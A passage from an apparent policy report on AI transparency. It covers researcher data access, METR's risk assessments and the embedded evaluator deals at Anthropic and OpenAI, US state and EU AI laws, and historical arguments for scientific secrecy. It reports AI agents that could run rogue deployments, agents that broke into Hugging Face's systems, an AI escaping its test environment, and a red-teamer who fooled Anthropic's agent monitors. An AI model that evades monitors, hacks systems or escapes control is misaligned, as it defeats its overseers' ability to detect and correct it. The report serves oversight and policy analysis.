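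The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. The law lets it do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would create a serious security weakness or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way of meeting the researcher's need. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide whether to change the request. So a company can object for the same reasons AI developers give for redactions, but a public authority settles the dispute.

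This procedure opened on 29 October 2025. The same article's older rules on publicly visible platform data give an early indication of how companies respond. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain such data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstacles to researchers' access. Companies that resist sharing public data will presumably resist sharing private data more, so a legal right of access needs a regulator willing to enforce it.

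The article would not cover the model in the worked example, which has no public users. A similar law for AI would need a different trigger, such as training compute or use for privileged tasks. It would also have to let researchers test models and computer systems, because they could learn little from a copy of a dataset about whether a monitor works.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's pilot with four AI companies in early 2026 shows how much vetted researchers can achieve without a legal right to access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR questioned the companies and ran its own tests of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The tests included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

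METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. None of the four companies' public documents had compared them all in this way, so the exercise gave the public a new comparison, even though the public saw little of the underlying evidence.

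METR still relied on the companies' word for some of that evidence, such as their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. But it could check Anthropic's monitoring much more directly. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks testing part of the system that the company uses to monitor its agents. He played the role of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

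If the monitors had also read Rein's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught him almost immediately. METR therefore thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to evade the monitors as he had, since they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. Charnock and colleagues note that Rein discovered several new vulnerabilities. A questionnaire would probably have missed them, because a company can't report flaws it hasn't found.

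### The pledges of September 2026

Interest in placing evaluators inside companies grew after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies then signed a White House accord that called for independent evaluation but gave no details on how it should work, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported.

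The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not want to approve the full text of reports.

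Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, and they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

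METR was the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can still publish without approval. Those at the bottom, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared its approach to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but a bank cannot choose its inspectors or decide how much each may see.

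OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organizations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, though it will also publish some findings.

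These terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

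thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce cannot publish its results on models OpenAI uses only in-house, so the public cannot see findings on the models for which tiered disclosure matters most. The post welcomes the embedded evaluation projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The projects are short pilots, so later ones could be broader, but OpenAI will decide whether that happens.

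### Who decides on redactions

METR's work at Anthropic soon showed how redactions can weaken a public report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

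Anthropic's reason makes sense, because evidence about what speeds up AI research would also show competitors what to copy, though the same reason could justify withholding almost anything on the subject. In October, news reports listed customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the narrow categories that Anthropic could ask METR to remove. But for the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

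The terms let METR tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo negotiated similar rights at OpenAI, which may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. These rights make it harder for a company to hide that material has been removed. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's interpretation, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible meanings.

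A better arrangement would give the full version to a regulator and let an independent body decide disputes over the public version, much as the coordinators do under the Digital Services Act. Competitors would learn no more than they do now, and the developer would lose its veto. Regulators would also need staff who can understand the evidence and keep it secure, and Kolt and colleagues think this will take governments considerable time.

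### Whether vetted evaluators stay independent

A company that chooses its own evaluators can favor lenient ones, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest because no uniform rules protect them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, whether or not anyone says so, that their access "comes at a cost".

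Embedded evaluators can have financial ties to the AI companies that choose them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

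METR avoids part of this problem by accepting no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Yet even unpaid evaluators depend on being invited back. After METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had shaped some of their judgements. It is reassuring that they disclosed this pressure, but it clearly affected how they wrote the report.

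One response is to use several evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so that a lenient report might stand out beside a tougher one. This helps less when the same company selects all the evaluators and assigns each a different subject. Funding evaluators publicly and letting a regulator appoint them would address the cause more directly, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that nobody had worked out who should pay. A regulator could also grow too close to the industry, although it would not lose its access for publishing bad news.

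### Problems that outsiders do not suspect

An evaluator with a narrow task can do excellent work and still miss the main danger. One example is METR's difficulty framing questions during its pilot. Another is the Hugging Face investigation, which METR and Redwood planned as a two-day visit to OpenAI. It grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They knew which event they were investigating, so they had some idea of what the records should contain.

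Unknown incidents are harder to study. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but the first phase of its agreement with OpenAI covers only one training run. If the allegation is right, most of the evidence on how OpenAI's agents misbehave may come from outside that run.

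Testing has a similar limit, because evaluators can only test a model in situations they have thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings tested.

Letting evaluators talk freely with employees is probably the best remedy. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, which is why she strongly objected to limiting evaluators to approved contacts. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company from rumours, but an evaluator may be unable to prove employees' most surprising claims.

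Employees must also feel safe talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow may say nothing.

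The detailed rules under the Digital Services Act offer a more modest remedy by requiring platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what they can request. An AI developer could likewise give evaluators an inventory of its internal models, monitoring records and past incidents, and let them choose what to examine.

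## What AI laws require developers to disclose

Parts of the tiered approach are already law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy much of California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal law, though Congress is considering one. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Under all four laws, the public gets a general account and an authority gets more sensitive reports. The laws differ in how much the authority sees, and none requires developers to tell the public about a particular model they keep in-house.

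### Who has to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in 2026, but that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

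A frontier developer with less revenue must publish a basic notice when it releases a model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clauses in all three states name only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller one would face for ignoring these duties.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The Act describes the resulting duties briefly, and the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that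 it complies in some other way. Most leading American developers signed in 2025, but xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
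| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Public | Safety framework; report at each release | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed to manage risk |
| Authority only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
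| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same as California | Same as California | Public version: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards. Authority's version: only what national security law requires |
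| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the public can read

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as Anthropic proposed, and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that evade control. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models in-house. A developer that makes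 a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

California's law lets each developer decide which AI abilities would be dangerous and what it will do about them. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its commitments, but not for committing to very little.

When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the part outside evaluators played. These requirements apply once the developer makes the model available to a third party, but giving an outside evaluator access does not count. Developers therefore don't have to publish a separate report on a model they keep in-house.

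Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, but does not have to judge whether its models are safe.

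The Illinois law bars an audit if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and it forbids tying the auditor's fee to the result. It doesn't settle whether a joint business group like the one Anthropic had with Accenture would count as a financial interest.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned those who certify or audit AI. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. As first written, neither bill would have given the public more information about the models.

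The European public may get less information than Californians do. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. But signatories of the Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, which leaves them much discretion.

### What only an authority sees

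European regulators receive fuller documents than American ones do. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it has given its full framework and a model report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The signatory can redact only what national security law requires. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order the developer to withdraw it.

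State officials may know no more than the public about the redacted parts of a framework. A developer in any of the three states must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require it to send that text to the state. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes, and the version she approved in March 2026 gives the attorney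 general no equivalent right.

That version does create an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can require further reports. Large developers must register with the office and name their main owners, and it will publish a list of registrants. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalties. In Illinois, the auditor can read everything, but the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

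Incident reports also go to an authority, and the states define incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The only other reportable incidents are actual catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, a company would not have to report that a spy had copied its most capable model if nobody was hurt.

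Whether SB 53 would require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack is arguable. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so the duty to report would depend mainly on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the law specifies. The European Code is much clearer. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights. They have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, ten after a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

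### How the laws treat internal models

The developer in the earlier worked example began using an unreleased model on 1 March to write its training code. If it were a large developer in California, its published framework would already explain how it manages the risks of internal use in general, but readers couldn't tell from the framework that this model existed.

SB 53 requires the company to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The first summary covering the new model might arrive around the end of May. The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so the company might leave out the three successful attempts to fool its monitor. It also wouldn't have to send a new report on 10 April, when it began using the model to generate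 training data for its successor. New York and Illinois have nearly the same rule, but their authorities must agree to any other schedule.

The summaries stay confidential in all three states. California will publish an annual report of anonymized, combined information on incidents, but SB 53 requires no such report on internal use. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these documents could contain information that might "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold the design of a monitor, but a weaker one for withholding the fact that an internal model is far ahead of anything on sale, which Charnock and colleagues think developers should publish.

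The European Code requires more detail, but usually later. A model report has to describe how the developer has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory generally updates the report at least every six months. The AI Office would learn from the report what the model in the example had been doing, but only once the company was ready to sell it.

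It is unclear whether EU law applies to a model that its developer never intends to sell. The AI Act imposes duties on those who put a model on the market and excludes research and development before that point. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company and the Commission could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the exemption applies.

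### What can lawfully stay out of sight

The model in the earlier example, trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, falls outside all three state laws. Its training compute is nine times the European threshold, so EU law would cover it if the developer sold it there.

The revenue test leaves a gap that may matter more. A company that raises several billion dollars from investors, trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, and never sells anything or releases the model is a frontier developer but not a large one. It does not have to write a safety framework, send summaries of internal risk, or publish a release report. It still has to report critical incidents and not mislead, but the main penalties do not apply to it. Anthropic's alternative test, based on spending, would probably cover such a company. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change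 the definitions, so the state has a way to close the gap.

Timing creates further gaps. A company's status depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can spend months above $500 million before it counts as large. Illinois will not require frameworks or audits until 2028. The EU gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a new model will pass the EU's threshold, but this notice does not go to the public.

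Military and national security work is largely outside these laws. The AI Act excludes AI systems made or used exclusively for those purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The American laws have no exemption as broad, but they exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or non-governmental body, which excludes government laboratories that train their own models. New York also exempts academic research at its universities.

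The laws cover foreign and out-of-state developers that want customers in these places. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes practically every major developer in the world. But New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a laboratory that kept its model and all its work in Texas.

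### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred promises to regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

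Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors check it again, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes the company fix any problems. None of these layers involves publishing a report or sending one to the government, so the accord concerns internal management more than disclosure. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism and applies only to companies that signed.

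The accord now has some deadlines. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in early December that the companies had promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House said the companies wanted the independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027.

Federal investigators may obtain more information than the accord provides. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on recent security incidents. A subpoena can cover material that no disclosure law does, but investigators generally need to suspect a problem first. A new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is also due to report on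 AI's risks and opportunities in early 2027.

### Attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove most of the American duties described above. Congress has resisted it so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws.

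The administration has also lobbied state legislators. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC has no authority to override state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. None of these actions is a statute, and an executive order cannot repeal SB 53.

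The serious proposals for a federal standard come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, combined transparency and incident reporting with a three-year limit on state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the existing floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling".

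In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would go further than the state laws in some respects. According to PolicyRisk, developers could withhold sensitive material from the public but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies. The government could order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and fine developers up to $10 million per violation per day for defying the order, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). In exchange, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

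The bill would leave the public dependent on what the regulator chose to release. It would create a confidential channel for incident reports and exempt developers' risk assessments from freedom-of-information requests. Yet in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

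Trahan has proposed new terms since October. On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, she published an outline that would keep more protective state laws in force and override only weaker ones. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those requirements would cover internal use, which the state laws regulate most lightly. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the full text was not yet public.

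Even a federal floor would cause disputes, because someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois' annual audit, for example, might have stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a federal audit but examine less. These disputes may stay theoretical for some time. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed about pre-emption, but none predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

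### The case that the laws ask too little

Critics can argue that the state penalties are too small to deter large developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is 0.015% of revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times as much. State penalties apply to each violation and can add up, and a lawsuit would embarrass the company. But a developer in a close race could easily decide that a few months' secrecy was worth a $1 million penalty.

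The states also rely heavily on developers to report on themselves. The developer writes the framework, assesses its own models, summarizes the results and chooses the redactions. Apart from the Illinois auditor, nobody outside the company has a standing right to compare the summary with the evidence. The bans on misleading statements help only if someone discovers a false one, and an accurate summary that left out an unfavorable result would be much harder to challenge.

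Some advocates think disclosure alone is insufficient. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules, and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. SB 53 gives a regulator no power to stop a company from using a model, even after reading an alarming summary. The regulator can pass incident reports to other officials, including the federal government, who might act on them. The European Commission has stronger powers, at least once a model is on the market.

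### The case that the laws burden firms without making anyone safer

The industry mainly objects that AI rules differ from state to state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that companies need one national standard and that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Based on its own assumptions, CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI.

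CCIA counted the effects of AI legislation in general, including 131 state bills enacted in 2025, so its count is very weak evidence about the frontier laws. Small businesses do not train models with 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard. A company can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency.

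The argument that the laws achieve little is better. According to SB 53's own findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, although not consistently enough. If so, the law partly requires what companies did anyway. It may make some frameworks worse, because a company that can be fined for breaking a specific promise has a reason to make vague ones. Schruers told the December panel that lawmakers should define what an audit measures before they require one. That is a fair criticism of Illinois, where an auditor could certify that a company had followed a weak plan.

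But these objections are mostly reasons to set firmer standards. If companies obey it, a law that stops them from quietly abandoning their frameworks has some value, even if they would have published the first versions anyway. The complaint about cost is also weakest for internal models, which the public knows least about. Large developers will already be writing summaries of the risks from these models every three months, so publishing a short redacted version would take little extra work.

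## The case for keeping dangerous work secret

Defenders of secrecy reject an assumption behind all these laws, that people are safer when they know more about dangerous work. They point out that an attacker can read a safety report as easily as a journalist can. Physicists had the same argument in 1939, when a few of them tried to stop publication in their own field.

### Szilard's campaign to withhold fission results

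The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons for more than five years before his colleagues took the idea seriously. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard took out a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one nucleus set off reactions in others, and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. His British colleagues thought the reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was foreign to science.

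In December 1938 scientists in Europe discovered that neutrons could split uranium, a process called fission. A bomb would be possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had proposed that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible.

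Both teams soon found that fission does release neutrons. Fermi agreed to delay the Columbia papers, but Joliot's team had already published its result. Szilard's group then cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who came first, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr, who later campaigned for an open world, also agreed to it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

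Joliot refused in April, and his laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. He believed in the international fellowship of science, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power research. An inaccurate American news release had also convinced his team that the main facts were already leaking. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The news prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries started official research programmes.

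Szilard had more success the following year. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a practical material for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realizing it, pointed towards the easiest route to a bomb.

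Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organized a committee to review fission papers before American journals printed them. Weart dates his proposal to about June 1940, while the US government's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates it to April. The committee was withholding every sensitive paper within weeks of its creation, and the government took no part in this.

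The carbon figure is the best historical evidence for secrecy, because withholding it may have kept Germany from building a working reactor. Weart claims only that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Germany would still have needed a huge industrial effort to build a bomb. Conditions for secrecy were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and the fall of France had made physicists willing to cooperate. Szilard's plan was also closer to tiered disclosure than to complete secrecy, since approved laboratories would have kept sharing their results.

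### Nuclear information that is "born secret"

After the war Congress turned this voluntary secrecy into law. Ordinary government information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be, but under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any classified document. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that people can go to prison for sharing such "restricted data" if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop them in advance.

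The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The writer Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and the magazine planned to print his article. Government lawyers accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together. Judge Robert Warren was somewhat apprehensive but granted a preliminary injunction.

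The case ended before any higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The injunction had delayed one magazine's article by about six months, but the lawsuit gave other people a reason to repeat Morland's reasoning, and the injunction could not stop them.

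Zhang and Henderson believe the rule could apply to AI. A chatbot that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might be communicating restricted data, even if it had combined facts from public sources. If the developer kept the model weights private and filtered the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. But if it published weights from which users could extract the information, the weights might be secret as soon as training put the information in them. A developer that had publicly warned about such risks would also struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect harm.

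This reading relies heavily on a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which does not bind other courts. The rule also covers only nuclear information, so Congress would have to pass a new law to protect AI algorithms or the genetic sequences of viruses in the same way. The rule could also conflict with disclosure duties, because a developer whose tests showed that a model could design a nuclear weapon might break the law by publishing the evidence. Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt that restricting information will work if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct it. They suggest concentrating on later steps, which for a nuclear weapon would presumably include controlling the uranium or plutonium.

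### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives defenders of secrecy terms for several ways that true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general concept that a capable person can develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which known facts are most dangerous, which saves an attacker from searching through many possibilities.

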